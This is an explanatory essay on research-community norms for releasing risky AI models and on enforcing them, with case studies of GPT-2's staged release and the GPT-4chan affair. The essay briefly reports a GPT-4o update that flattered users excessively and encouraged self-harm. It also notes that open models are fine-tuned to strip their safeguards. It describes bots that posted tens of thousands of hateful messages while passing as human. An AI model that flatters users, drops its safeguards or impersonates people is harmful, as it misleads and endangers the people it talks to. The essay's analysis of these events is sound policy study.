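# Norms for releasing risky AI models in research communities, and whether they can be enforced

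## What a release norm is and what would make it enforceable

A release norm is a shared expectation among researchers about when, and in what form, they should share a model that could do harm. AI research has long had a strong norm of openness, under which researchers publish their papers and share their code so that others can build on them. The argument over exceptions became public in February 2019, when OpenAI announced that it would not immediately release the full version of its text generator GPT-2. Researchers have argued since then about which models call for such caution and who, if anyone, may decide that for others.

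The argument centres on a model's *weights*, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model responds to an input. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model, or change it by *fine-tuning*, which means training it further on new data at a small fraction of the original cost. A model is *open-weight* if anyone may download its weights.

### Release and deployment

Releasing a model means making it, or what is needed to rebuild it, available to people outside the group that made it, while deploying a model means putting it into use with real users. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers may have deployed a model to millions of people while releasing very little. A student who uploads weights to a public site has released a model but may never deploy it. *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms*, a May 2022 Stanford post by Liang, Bommasani and colleagues that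 also proposed a review board, makes roughly this distinction. It uses "release" for access given to outside researchers and sets products aside.

They break a release decision into four questions: what to release, to whom, when, and how. Possible recipients range from colleagues the developer trusts, through people who apply and are approved (*gated access*), to the general public. Timing depends partly on the model, for example on its safety tests, and partly on outside circumstances, such as which comparable models people can already get. "How" covers what happens after release, including whether users can report faults and whether the developer tells them about updates. In a *staged release*, the developer widens access step by step, with a check at each step.

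Limits on release would not be entirely new to the field. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, pointed out that most laboratories do not always publish fully runnable systems, often for practical or commercial reasons.

Liang and colleagues divide what developers can release into direct assets, which give access to an existing model, and indirect assets, which help someone understand how a model was made or build another. The most common direct asset in 2022 was an API, which lets outsiders send requests to a model that stays on the developer's machines.

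| What outsiders get | Kind of asset | What they can do with it | Can the developer take it back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results of a test the developer runs for them | Direct | Learn how the model does on that test | Access, yes; results, no |
| API access | Direct | Query the model, sometimes fine-tune it | Yes |
| Weights | Direct | Run, study and alter the model | No |
| A paper | Indirect | Learn how the developer built the model | No |
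| Training code and data | Indirect | Train a similar model, given enough computing power | No |

A paper is also a release, because a rich laboratory could use a sufficiently detailed one to rebuild the model, although Liang and colleagues add that in practice a paper alone is not enough for full reproduction. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes making a component available from giving people practical access to it, since many people who can download a model's weights lack the computers to run them.

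### Nobody can recall a copied file

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of its closed models, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. Later that year it released an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, which it cannot roll back in the same way. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares the two cases and puts downloads of gpt-oss-120b from Hugging Face, a large model-sharing site, at over three million a month.

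According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment guided by over 100 experts, removing a model from a hosting site is a significant barrier to many casual misusers. A motivated person can still find a copy posted elsewhere or use one already saved on a disk.

Release norms are hard to enforce because a dangerous model keeps working after the person who released it is punished. Punishment may slow the spread a little, and it may deter others if they expect to be punished too. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close one that is already open. Waiting therefore preserves the choice of whether to release. It also has drawbacks, and people disagree about how serious they are.

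### Openness and restraint

People who hold the weights can test a developer's claims themselves. They can attack the model with the same tools a real attacker would use, and they can study its inner workings in ways an API does not permit. Casper and colleagues note that when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, independent safety researchers could study a model near the frontier. Scientists can also replicate an experiment on downloaded weights years later, whereas a company can change or retire a model behind an API at any time.

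Open weights also spread power more widely. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, so without open weights a few firms decide what the best models may do and for whom. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues list the developer's inability to withdraw access among the properties that produce the benefits of openness. A hospital that runs a model on its own machines keeps its patients' records in the building, and no supplier can cut off its access to the model.

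Kapoor and colleagues also want critics to provide better evidence of harm by measuring *marginal risk*, the danger a release adds to what closed models and existing technology already make possible. Their example of inadequate evidence is an MIT study from October 2023, which examined what open language models could tell someone trying to make pandemic pathogens and in effect recommended banning open weights. The study did not compare the models with an ordinary web search. Follow-up work by the RAND research institute and by OpenAI made that comparison, and neither found that people with a language model did significantly better than people with only the internet.

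The case for restraint is just as concrete. Anyone who has a model's weights can turn off any filter that came with them and fine-tune the model to stop refusing harmful requests. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards, and they report that modified open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Because this harm is already happening, the case for restraint doesn't depend on forecasts about bioweapons.

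Advocates of openness often borrow an argument from open-source software, where public code helps defenders find and fix faults. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) argues that this applies poorly to AI models, because researching their faults takes a long time, the fixes are often not straightforward, and nobody can make users install them. The paper adds that developers can get many of the same benefits in other ways, such as giving researchers and auditors supervised access.

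The evidence that marginal risk is low also goes out of date. The RAND and OpenAI studies tested models that existed by early 2024. By August 2025, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), OpenAI's own tests put gpt-oss-120b only 1.2 percentage points behind its frontier closed model on practical biological knowledge and troubleshooting, and the best models came within five points of the estimated level of human experts. A high test score doesn't establish that a model could help someone build a weapon, but researchers need to repeat the comparison with a search engine for each generation of models. Kapoor and colleagues themselves warned that low marginal risk today does not prove low risk later.

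The two sides agree on more than their slogans suggest. Kapoor and colleagues accept that open release is irreversible, and Seger and colleagues accept that open-sourcing has so far brought substantial net benefits for most software and AI development. Even *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which firmly favors restraint, grants that open weights have clear benefits and can advance safety research. It rejects a standing commitment to publish, but absolutely rules out release only for models capable of creating weapons of mass destruction.

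Much of the remaining disagreement is about facts. Whittlestone and Ovadya sort it into beliefs about risks, future needs, and efficacy, meaning whether withholding a model achieves anything if another group will soon release the same thing. No laboratory can settle the question of efficacy by examining its own model, because the answer depends on what other groups do.

### The least cautious group decides

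Suppose several groups could each release much the same model, and that releasing it would in fact do more harm than good. Each group honestly estimates the balance and acts on its own estimate. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, showed that the harmful release then happens too often, and more often the more groups there are. If each of N groups has a probability p of wrongly releasing, and their errors are independent, the probability that at least one does so is

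1 − (1 − p)^N.

If 20 groups each independently have a 5% chance of wrongly releasing a risky model, the chance that all of them hold back is 0.95^20, or about 36%. The chance that at least one releases it is therefore about 64%, and after one release everybody else can copy the file.

No group in this model is selfish or reckless, and their errors are not biased in either direction. Mistaken releases are likely because the most optimistic estimate decides the outcome, whereas a vote would follow the middle one. Partial compliance with a norm leaves much of the risk in place. If a norm stopped ten of the twenty groups from ever making the mistake, the chance that at least one of the other ten would make it would still be 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. To reduce the total risk to the 5% of a single group, each of the twenty would have to cut its own error rate to about 0.25%.

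The 64% figure assumes that laboratories err independently, which makes it too high. Real laboratories read the same papers and run similar safety tests, so their mistakes overlap. If all twenty always made the same judgment, the figure would fall to 5%. But laboratories also differ in how careful they are, and the careful ones, which were already the least likely to err, tend to adopt a norm first.

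Bostrom and colleagues offer several remedies. One is for each actor to require a higher estimated benefit before going ahead. In their worked example, which measures values and errors in standard deviations, an actor should go ahead only if it estimates the benefit to be above 0.54 when there are two actors, or above 1 when there are four. Another remedy is for the actors to defer to a common procedure. American microbiologists did this in 1974, when they suspended research on recombinant DNA until the Asilomar conference agreed on guidelines in February 1975.

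The most serious objection comes from the same paper. Much of what people now regard as progress began with mavericks whom their contemporaries would have stopped, and Daniel Ellsberg would probably have lost a vote among those able to leak the Pentagon Papers. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an online reply, builds on that concession. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successful mavericks better than the failed ones, and that earlier scholars may have been so deferential that some unilateral action was a useful corrective. Both answers are conjectures. Requiring unanimous consent would not solve the problem either, because it would give the most fearful group a veto, which they treat as the same curse in reverse.

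### Norms, laws, contracts and company policies

When researchers defer to their community, they are often deferring to a norm. In *The Grammar of Society*, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri argues that a norm exists when enough people know of a rule and prefer to follow it, provided they expect others to follow it and believe others think it ought to be followed. Someone who queues for a bus will start pushing once everybody else does. This makes release norms fragile, because a researcher who sees rivals upload comparable models every month has little reason to expect others in the field to hold back.

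A law does not depend on such expectations in the same way, because the state backs it with formal penalties and applies it even to people who never agreed to it. A contract, such as the licence that comes with a model's weights, binds those who accept its terms. Kapoor and colleagues observe, however, that restrictions on use are hard to enforce and easy for malicious users to ignore. A company policy binds the company's staff, and management can rewrite it. One example is Google's stated practice, quoted by Whittlestone and Ovadya in 2019, of reviewing research for possible abuse before sharing it.

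No person or body can enact or repeal a community norm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) reports the view that this makes norms hard to regulate with, because there is no simple way to change one on purpose. The penalties for breaking a norm are informal. Bicchieri's examples range from gossip to open censure (public disapproval with no formal penalty) and ostracism, and she adds that a norm may not be enforced at all.

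Norms are also hard to observe, because when nobody breaks one, an onlooker cannot tell whether the norm stopped anyone or nobody wanted to break it. A laboratory that keeps its model weights private may be following a norm or protecting a product, and Seger and colleagues cite both competitive concerns and worries about misuse among laboratories' reasons. The absence of releases is therefore weak evidence that a norm works. Better evidence comes from cases in which somebody released a model, or wanted to, and other people tried to stop or punish them.

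### The five tests

Whether a community can enforce a release norm, as opposed to merely endorsing it, depends on five things.

1. *A stated rule.* People must be able to know in advance that they are about to break it: "no diving" on the wall of a swimming pool passes this test, and "behave sensibly" fails it. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020) called the field's norms fragmented and in many cases contradictory. Liang and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the community lacked norms on release, and in 2026 Tse and colleagues still found no agreed risk thresholds specific to open-weight models.

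2. *Someone who detects breaches.* A speed limit on a road without cameras or patrols slows only the drivers who would have slowed down anyway. A public upload is easy to spot. What the developer tested beforehand is not, and Casper and colleagues stress that nobody can centrally monitor what people later do with their copies.

3. *Someone entitled to judge them.* Footballers accept a penalty from the referee that they would laugh at from a spectator. Biology has specialist organisations that classify microorganisms by risk, and Whittlestone and Ovadya held these up as a precedent for AI research.

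4. *A sanction that hurts.* If the parking fine is smaller than the parking fee, drivers will simply pay the fine. Disapproval may ruin a young academic's chances of a job and mean nothing to an anonymous hobbyist. Heavier sanctions usually require a *gatekeeper*, a body that controls something researchers need, such as publication, funding or hosting.

5. *Reach over those likely to offend.* A landlord can bar a troublemaker from his pub, and the troublemaker can drink across the road. The unilateralist's curse makes this test severe, because a norm that binds nineteen groups leaves the twentieth free to release. The number of possible offenders is also rising: *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) reports that creators of open-weight models have multiplied faster than creators of closed ones since 2023.

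Each test can be applied before or after release. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy* concludes that every step before release matters more because release is irreversible. But outsiders often do not know that the model exists at that stage, and the only people in a position to refuse are those with some hold over the developer, such as an employer or a funder. Anyone can see and condemn a breach after release, but by then other people have the weights.

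## GPT-2: one laboratory tries to set a norm by example

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text, on 14 February 2019. Given two sentences about unicorns in the Andes, it could write a coherent nine-paragraph news article. OpenAI released a paper, a much smaller version of the model and the code for generating text with it, but withheld the full model, the training code and the full dataset. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) gave "concerns about malicious applications of the technology" as the reason and called the decision "an experiment in responsible disclosure".

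OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 to write fake news, impersonate others in emails and automate abuse on social media. It had no power to stop another laboratory from releasing a similar model. It could only set an example, explain its reasons and hope that others would follow. The legal scholar Crootof (2019) called OpenAI a "norm entrepreneur" for this approach in *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms*.

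### Nine months of releases

OpenAI built GPT-2 in four sizes. It measured size in parameters, meaning the number of weights, and published the smallest version first.

| 2019 | Parameters | What came with the model |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Samples written by all four sizes, and a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | A report on the experience so far, and a template contract for sharing models |
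| November | 1.5 billion | A stronger detector and an updated report |

OpenAI improvised part of its release plan. According to MIT Technology Review, it first said simply that it was withholding the model, and began to speak of a "staged release" only in May. In August, OpenAI said it planned to release the largest version within a few months, but that misuse of the 774-million-parameter version or a partner's findings could change the plan. It didn't say how much misuse would lead it to do so.

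By November other groups had published larger language models, so withholding GPT-2 achieved even less than before. OpenAI completed the staged release anyway, to give the field a test case.

### What OpenAI learned by waiting

Four research institutions studied the unreleased models. At Cornell University, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain showed people GPT-2 news stories that a person had selected. In one group, 72% found the stories credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. Kreps and McCain later compared model sizes without human selection. On a ten-point credibility scale, stories from the 355-million-parameter model scored 6.07, those from the 774-million-parameter model 6.72, and those from the full model 6.91.

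OpenAI treated the small step up from its previous release as a reason to release the full model. That is a fair argument about marginal risk, but OpenAI had set the baseline itself by publishing the smaller model three months earlier. A developer could use the same argument to justify every release in a series, as long as each step is small enough.

The Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist texts, and found that it could produce consistent propaganda for each ideology. Fine-tuning also made the output much harder for an existing detector to catch. The other two partners, the universities of Oregon and Texas, worked on bias and on detection.

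OpenAI's own detector recognised text from the full model about 95% of the time. In August the company had estimated that a detector in real use would need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy. Lower accuracy can produce too many false alarms. If machines wrote 100 of the 10,000 posts on a forum, a detector that classified 95% of both kinds correctly would flag 95 machine-written posts and 495 human-written ones, so about five in six flags would be wrong.

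*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's final report on the case, also describes how OpenAI staff looked for actual misuse by monitoring public forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate movements. They found people talking about misusing GPT-2 but nobody writing code to do so, and the talk had declined by mid-May. The staff attributed this talk to the media attention that followed the February announcement, which means that the warning had itself drawn attention to the danger.

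Forum monitoring mostly detects amateurs. Solaiman and colleagues concede that state agencies and sophisticated criminals are much harder to observe, and they knew of several governments that had experimented with GPT-2. No one knows whether the delay prevented any harm. The smaller versions were public for months without visible misuse, so perhaps the largest would also have been harmless if released in February.

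### Who followed the example

Several laboratories held models back over the next few months. Hugging Face limited its release of a chatbot and described how people could misuse it. A team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI built Grover, a model that writes fake news, to help researchers learn to detect it. The team decided against publishing the large version, partly because of OpenAI's argument, but let researchers get it by email and made it public several months later.

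AI21 Labs, a start-up, released a text generator with 345 million parameters because it was "equivalent in size to the publicly released versions of Grover and GPT-2". (OpenAI later gave the size of that GPT-2 model as 355 million.) AI21 had turned OpenAI's example into a size limit that let developers publish any model no larger than those already public. Such a limit rises whenever a laboratory releases a larger model, and OpenAI was releasing a larger version of GPT-2 every three months.

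Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, gave the most instructive response. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, Leahy (2019) described training a full-sized copy for about a week on Google's chips. He announced that he would publish it on 1 July, explained his reasons at length and asked people to prove him wrong. An hour with OpenAI staff did not persuade him, but after a conversation with Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute he decided to keep the model private, and he announced this within about a week. He still stood by most of what he had written about GPT-2. He changed his mind because he came to think that somebody would one day build something truly dangerous, and that researchers needed to be in the habit of respecting each other's safety concerns before then.

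The hope of establishing a norm did change Leahy's decision, but he gave up little by withholding his model. He acknowledged in an *Addendum* that it performed significantly worse than OpenAI's model, and worse even than the small version already public, and he called his decision mostly symbolic. His code stayed online, with instructions for rebuilding the dataset. The poor result had at first made him more inclined to publish, since a bad copy could hardly hurt anyone. His case is decent evidence that argument can persuade a researcher who asks for it, but poor evidence about people who have a working copy and don't want to discuss whether to release it.

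In August, Gokaslan and Cohen (2019) released OpenGPT-2, a model similar to GPT-2 that they had built as master's students at Brown University, with no previous experience in language modelling. They reasoned that if they could do it, an overwhelming number of others could too, and that defenders needed large models to detect machine-written text. During roughly the last three months of OpenAI's staged release, anyone could download a comparable model.

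Earlier that month OpenAI had reported speaking with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, though no full-sized model was yet public. OpenAI took this as a sign that coordination was "difficult, but possible". Some of the groups may have been protecting commercial systems rather than following anyone's example, and OpenAI noted that the conversations touched on proprietary work. Either way, this is an example of the unilateralist's curse, because two students who disagreed with the groups' restraint could end it by releasing their own replica.

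### Publicity, pretext and open science

A day after the announcement, Howard (2019) reported in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* that academic language researchers had reacted mostly badly. They complained that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had no reason to withhold it except to generate media hype. Other critics suggested that the company rename itself "ClosedAI". EFF, a digital-rights group, criticised OpenAI for hinting at dangers without backing them up, but left open whether withholding the model was right.

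Crootof takes the suspicion seriously and calls it the pretext problem, because a laboratory can overstate a danger to justify secrecy that suits it anyway. She answers that a laboratory can still show what its system does and explain why it is withholding it, so that others can ridicule a bad excuse. That helps but is not quite enough, because in February nobody outside OpenAI could test the full model, which left critics with little to go on besides OpenAI's own samples. The November release counts against the simplest charge, that OpenAI was hiding a product, but it doesn't answer the charge of publicity-seeking, since OpenAI had already received the attention nine months earlier.

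Secrecy also favours large institutions over small ones. OpenAI's partnerships reduced this disadvantage for four universities and institutes, but each agreement took extensive negotiation. Solaiman and colleagues list fairness to researchers with little computing power among the problems they had not solved.

### When publishing helps defenders

OpenAI took the phrase "responsible disclosure" from computer security, where a researcher who finds a flaw in a program tells its maker first and the public later. OpenAI's critics also cited security practice. Gokaslan pointed out that the delay for a software flaw is often about a month, and Salesforce's chief scientist, Richard Socher, made a similar appeal when his company published its model CTRL immediately and in full. Socher had earlier criticised OpenAI, arguing that such models were not dangerous. By the time of CTRL he accepted that they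 were, and argued that the danger made openness more important.

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) argues that AI researchers rely too heavily on this comparison with software flaws. Software flaws suit disclosure unusually well. The maker can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and computers install it over the internet. Attackers might well have found the flaw on their own. Other fields lack these advantages. In 2003 a security researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace master-key systems by hand, building by building. At the extreme, the blueprint of a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a better bunker.

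To judge a publication, Shevlane and Dafoe first ask what it gives an attacker. It adds little if the attacker would have had the knowledge anyway or could not use it. Those who gain most fall in a "Goldilocks zone", able to apply the knowledge but unable to discover it. Which people those are depends on what the researcher releases. A strong group may need only the idea in the paper, while the code helps less skilled people and the weights help anyone who can't afford the training. (By this measure Leahy's published code was a substantial release.)

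To judge what defenders gain, they then ask whether defenders already knew about the threat, whether publication will lead more people to work on a defence, whether a good defence exists, and what it would take to get everyone to adopt it.

AI often does badly on the last two questions, because AI misuse tends to exploit social habits. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who imitated a chief executive's voice over the phone. They exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which nobody can patch or would want to. Readers who learn to distrust machine-written news may also come to distrust accurate news.

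Detectors help less than one would hope, because attackers can use public ones to improve their forgeries. When the Grover team ran the model's articles through a detector and discarded the ones it caught, the remaining articles were harder to detect. The defenders are also often companies such as Facebook, whose researchers could probably have discovered the paper's insight on their own.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will do net harm to security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing computer security research does. They count only deliberate misuse and the defences against it, not the other benefits of open research. Even when publishing does net harm to security, the scientific benefits may therefore outweigh that harm.

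Shevlane and Dafoe disagree most sharply with Gokaslan and Cohen about the argument that somebody else will publish anyway. They want researchers to ignore it and ask instead what decision they would want "rolled out across the whole field". If everyone assumes restraint is futile, it becomes futile. But the advice is demanding for a researcher who has good reason to think others won't follow it, since she gives up the benefits of publishing and prevents nothing. It makes most sense once a norm already exists, and in 2019 there wasn't one. By then, OpenAI itself had partly accepted the futility argument. Solaiman and colleagues wrote that secrecy was no longer a valid strategy, because the company had already described GPT-2 and motivated people could replicate it.

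### What researchers wanted in 2019

Shortly before the final release, between 16 September and 13 October 2019, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2021) surveyed people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. They contacted 3,030 researchers, and 524 (17%) completed at least part of the survey. Respondents were more likely than non-respondents to be academics and had fewer citations.

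One survey question was whether "machine learning research institutions (including firms, governments, and universities) should practice pre-publication review". The survey defined this as a strong norm or policy of discussing the ethics of publication whenever work had some chance of causing harm. The lead and senior authors had to take part, the discussion had to last at least an hour, and it had to be able to affect a real decision, such as whether to keep part of the research private. Taking into account the time this would require of researchers, 20% of respondents strongly agreed and 39% somewhat agreed.

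Zhang and colleagues also asked which parts of a piece of research must be shared every time. 84% said this of a high-level description of the methods, but only 22% said it of the trained model. Most researchers thought sharing a model should be encouraged but not required. On this evidence, the norm of openness that OpenAI had supposedly violated was weakest for trained models, which were what OpenAI had withheld.

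None of this shows whether researchers would have punished anybody. Agreeing that institutions should hold an hour's discussion commits a researcher to very little. In the survey, 31% said they would resign or threaten to resign if their organisation took up lethal autonomous weapons, but there was no similar question about a colleague who published a risky model.

The Partnership on AI, a consortium of technology companies, academics and civil society groups, tried to turn such attitudes into a procedure. It co-hosted a discussion with OpenAI in March 2019, and in June the two began a project on publication norms. They wanted to write questions for scientists to consider before publishing and frameworks for making the decision. Internal review and staged release were among the possible tools they considered. By November the project had published nothing, though some member organisations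 were already trying out its ideas.

Solaiman and colleagues mention Salesforce's decision to publish CTRL as one of the trials. A company that had released its full model immediately could thus count as an early user of the same project. Under a norm of this kind, researchers should think before they publish, but an outsider who sees only the published model can't tell whether they did.

### The example and the contract

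OpenAI did write one set of enforceable rules during these months, in the contract it offered to research partners. The contract and the public example compare as follows on the five tests.

| Test | Partners under contract | Everybody else |
|---|---|---|
| Stated rule | Approved uses only, and no passing the model on | Release in steps and look for harm in between |
| Detection | A progress update every four weeks, and any manuscript 30 days before submission | Public uploads are visible, but OpenAI mostly could not learn how replications were going |
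| Judge | OpenAI | Nobody |
| Sanction | Loss of the licence, and unlimited liability | Criticism |
| Reach | At most four institutions | Anyone able to train a copy |

The contract also let OpenAI veto a partner's publications, but only on safety grounds. Partners accepted these terms because OpenAI had a model they wanted to study. Someone who trains a copy needs nothing from OpenAI and so has no reason to sign.

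The public rule was too vague for anyone to clearly break. Gokaslan and Cohen could say that they too had weighed the risks before releasing their model. The norm was still vague when OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in 2025. By then OpenAI had test scores, which are a better guide to danger than parameter counts, but the field had no agreed threshold, so OpenAI had to decide for itself what score would be too high.

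An organization to judge model releases might have been easier to find. Zhang and colleagues asked researchers how much they trusted various organizations to shape AI in the public interest. On a scale from 0 to 3, scientific associations scored above 2 and the Partnership on AI scored 1.89. But the Partnership was still collecting views on what the norms should be, and it did not rule on OpenGPT-2.

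OpenAI did not try to punish the students either, perhaps rightly, given how little harm anyone could find. In its November report, it thanked Leahy, who kept his copy private, and Gokaslan and Cohen, who published theirs, in the same list of people who had given helpful comments.

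## GPT-4chan: a public censure and who signed it

In June 2022, three years after GPT-2, several hundred AI researchers tried to discipline Yannic Kilcher over a language model by signing a public statement condemning him. Kilcher, a machine learning researcher best known for YouTube videos that explain new papers, had trained the model on hate speech, used it to post on an internet forum and put it online for anyone to download. The company hosting the model had blocked it about two weeks before the statement appeared.

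### What Kilcher did

4chan is a forum where people post anonymously. Its "politically incorrect" board, known as /pol/, is notorious for racism, antisemitism, misogyny and conspiracy theories. To help researchers study the board, *Raiders of the Lost Kek* (Papasavva, Zannettou and colleagues, 2020) presents a public archive of 134.5 million of its posts from June 2016 to November 2019.

Kilcher used this archive to fine-tune GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter open-weight model from EleutherAI, a collective of independent researchers. The work took about three months. Andrey Kurenkov, a Stanford PhD student, wrote the fullest account of the affair for The Gradient (2022). He found in the project's chat logs that Kilcher's team had first planned a research paper on whether the model could pass for human on 4chan. The team dropped the paper, but Kilcher ran the test anyway.

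Nine bots posted on /pol/ for 24 hours and wrote about 15,000 messages, which Kilcher said was more than a tenth of the board's posts that day. He adjusted them and ran them for another day. The Next Web gives the total as over 30,000 posts in 7,000 threads. Brookings, an American think tank, noted that nobody told 4chan's users they were dealing with an AI. Users did notice that someone who appeared to be in the Seychelles was posting everywhere, and they argued about whether it was a bot, a government agent or a team of people. According to *‘This breaches every principle of human research ethics’* (Mellor, 2022), empty posts gave the bots away. The model had learned to imitate people who post a picture without any text, but the bots couldn't post pictures.

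On 3 June Kilcher published a video about the project. He also announced it on Reddit as ykilcher, in a post titled *This is the worst AI ever*, which linked to the weights on Hugging Face, the code for running the model, the training data and a website where anyone could try it. He did not release the code for the bots. The model's documentation warned that it would probably produce racist and otherwise hateful text, and strongly recommended against deploying it without strict limits.

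Kilcher had deployed the model by running the bots and released it by uploading the weights, and people could object to each act separately.

### How Hugging Face came to block the model

Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a doctor and AI safety researcher in Adelaide, alerted Hugging Face on Twitter on the day the video came out. By 6 June the argument had reached the model's own page. There KCramer, in *Decision to Post*, asked Kilcher why he had thought it a good idea to let the model write 30,000 unfiltered posts. (KCramer was Kathryn Cramer, a graduate student at the University of Vermont.)

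Oakden-Rayner joined the thread and said there was nothing wrong with building and testing such a model, but she objected to letting anyone download it. She pointed out that medical researchers often share sensitive data through a registration system, where applicants describe their project and sign an agreement. In one case, they must first pass a course in research ethics. She wanted the same kind of system for models that could do harm.

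Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, replied that after much internal debate the company had decided to keep the model up. He called the 4chan experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate". But Kilcher had warned people clearly, and Hugging Face had switched off the widget that let visitors try the model on its page. Delangue also thought the model could help researchers understand the parts of the web that already end up in other models' training data.

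Several users answered that switching off the widget missed the main danger, since anyone with the weights could generate posts automatically and in bulk, as Kilcher had just shown. Hugging Face rushed out a gated-access feature it had already been working on, and Delangue announced on 7 June that it was live. He then told Vice, for an article dated the same day, that the company had gone further and blocked all downloads (*AI Trained on 4Chan Becomes ‘Hate Speech Machine’*, 2022).

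In a second thread, *Conditions for availability*, Hugging Face staff explained why they changed their minds. They had reexamined the model "as the community spoke out". They had wanted to protect open research, limit the spread of content that hurts people, and work things out with the developer. They tried working with the developer first, but ran out of time and decided that the harm mattered more than the research.

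Kilcher said he would accept any warnings or registration requirements the company wanted, but he argued against wording that would rule out all experiments with people. One commenter found it hard to believe he was acting in good faith, because he had tweeted that "AI Ethics people" were "just mad I Rick rolled them", meaning they had fallen for his prank.

Hugging Face eventually made the block indefinite, saying it could find no licence or gate that would *ensure* people used the model only for research. Even the medical systems Oakden-Rayner recommended don't meet this very high standard, because they rely on signed promises. Almost any open-weight model would also fail it, but Hugging Face did not apply it to the others.

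All of this seems to have happened before the petition. Liang and Reich's statement came out on 21 June, two weeks after the downloads stopped. The newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge covered the indefinite block the day after Hugging Face announced it. Its article discusses the critics at length but does not mention a petition, so the indefinite block probably came first too.

The criticism that changed what happened to the model came from a handful of people who complained directly to Hugging Face, which controlled the file. Within days they got the company to reverse a decision it had just defended in public, but they were too late to contain the model. People had downloaded it more than 1,400 times, and when a user complained in the first thread that the new gate didn't work, another replied with links to a full copy on GitHub and the Internet Archive.

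### What the statement condemned

Percy Liang, a computer scientist, and Rob Reich, a political scientist, both at Stanford, titled their three-paragraph statement "Condemning the deployment of GPT-4chan". A month earlier, Liang and colleagues had argued that the field needed norms for releasing models. Liang and Reich began the statement by conceding that the field still had no norms for developing or deploying models responsibly, but they wrote that members of the AI community must still condemn clearly irresponsible practices.

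They then described how Kilcher had trained a model on a board linked to white supremacist violence, including the mass shooting in Buffalo the month before, and used it to post over 30,000 hateful comments without identifying the author as a machine. They accepted that someone might have a good reason to train a model on toxic speech, such as to detect it, but said that deploying this bot "does not meet any test of reasonableness" and that Kilcher's actions deserved censure.

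If the field had no norms, the best case against Kilcher is that he broke much older ones, at least by running the bots. People already disapproved of impersonation and of flooding a public place with racist abuse, and they didn't need a special rule about language models to see that he had done both.

Liang and Reich's statement condemns the deployment of GPT-4chan but doesn't cover the release of its weights, so it sets no norm for releasing models. It never mentions Hugging Face or the downloads, and the word "release" appears only once, in a sentence reporting Kilcher's description of the affair as a prank. Someone who had uploaded the same file with the same warnings, but never run a bot, would have done nothing that the statement condemns.

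Two early accounts of the statement missed this distinction, and a researcher who relied on either would have learned the wrong rule. AI Business' *AI community condemns YouTuber's language model prank* reported that the researchers were condemning the *creation* of the model, which the statement had explicitly excused. Vee (2022), in *Automated Trolling*, an essay by a writing scholar at the University of Pittsburgh, described the statement as a censure of the model's *release*.

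Liang and Reich could have written a rule about releasing model weights, because researchers in this area were already following something like one. In The Gradient, Kurenkov lists four earlier projects that used language models to generate hate speech in order to improve its detection. None released a model trained for that purpose. Perhaps Liang and Reich thought fewer people would sign a statement that took a position on open weights. Most people can agree that secretly posting racist messages is wrong, whatever they think about openness.

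The statement also makes no demands. It doesn't ask Kilcher to apologise, Hugging Face to change its policy, or conferences and employers to do anything about him.

### Who signed

By 5 July, 360 people had signed. This table groups them by the job and affiliation each person gave. A few fit more than one row, and another reader might place some of them differently.

| | First 41 names | Other 319 names | All 360 |
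|---|---|---|---|
| University and research institute staff | 30 | 98 | 128 |
| Company staff | 9 | 118 | 127 |
| Students | 1 | 89 | 90 |
| Non-profits, hospitals, schools, unclear | 1 | 14 | 15 |

Academics and company employees each made up a little over a third of the signatories, and students a quarter. About 25 of the company employees worked at Google or its sister company DeepMind, 12 at Microsoft and three at OpenAI. They signed as individuals, and no company signed.

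The first 41 names are in alphabetical order, from Yoshua Bengio to Adina Williams, and the 42nd is out of order. Of those 41 signatories, twelve listed an affiliation with Mila, the Montreal institute of which Bengio was scientific director, and six listed Stanford, which together make up 44% of the group. Only 27 of the other 319 signatories (8%) listed either affiliation.

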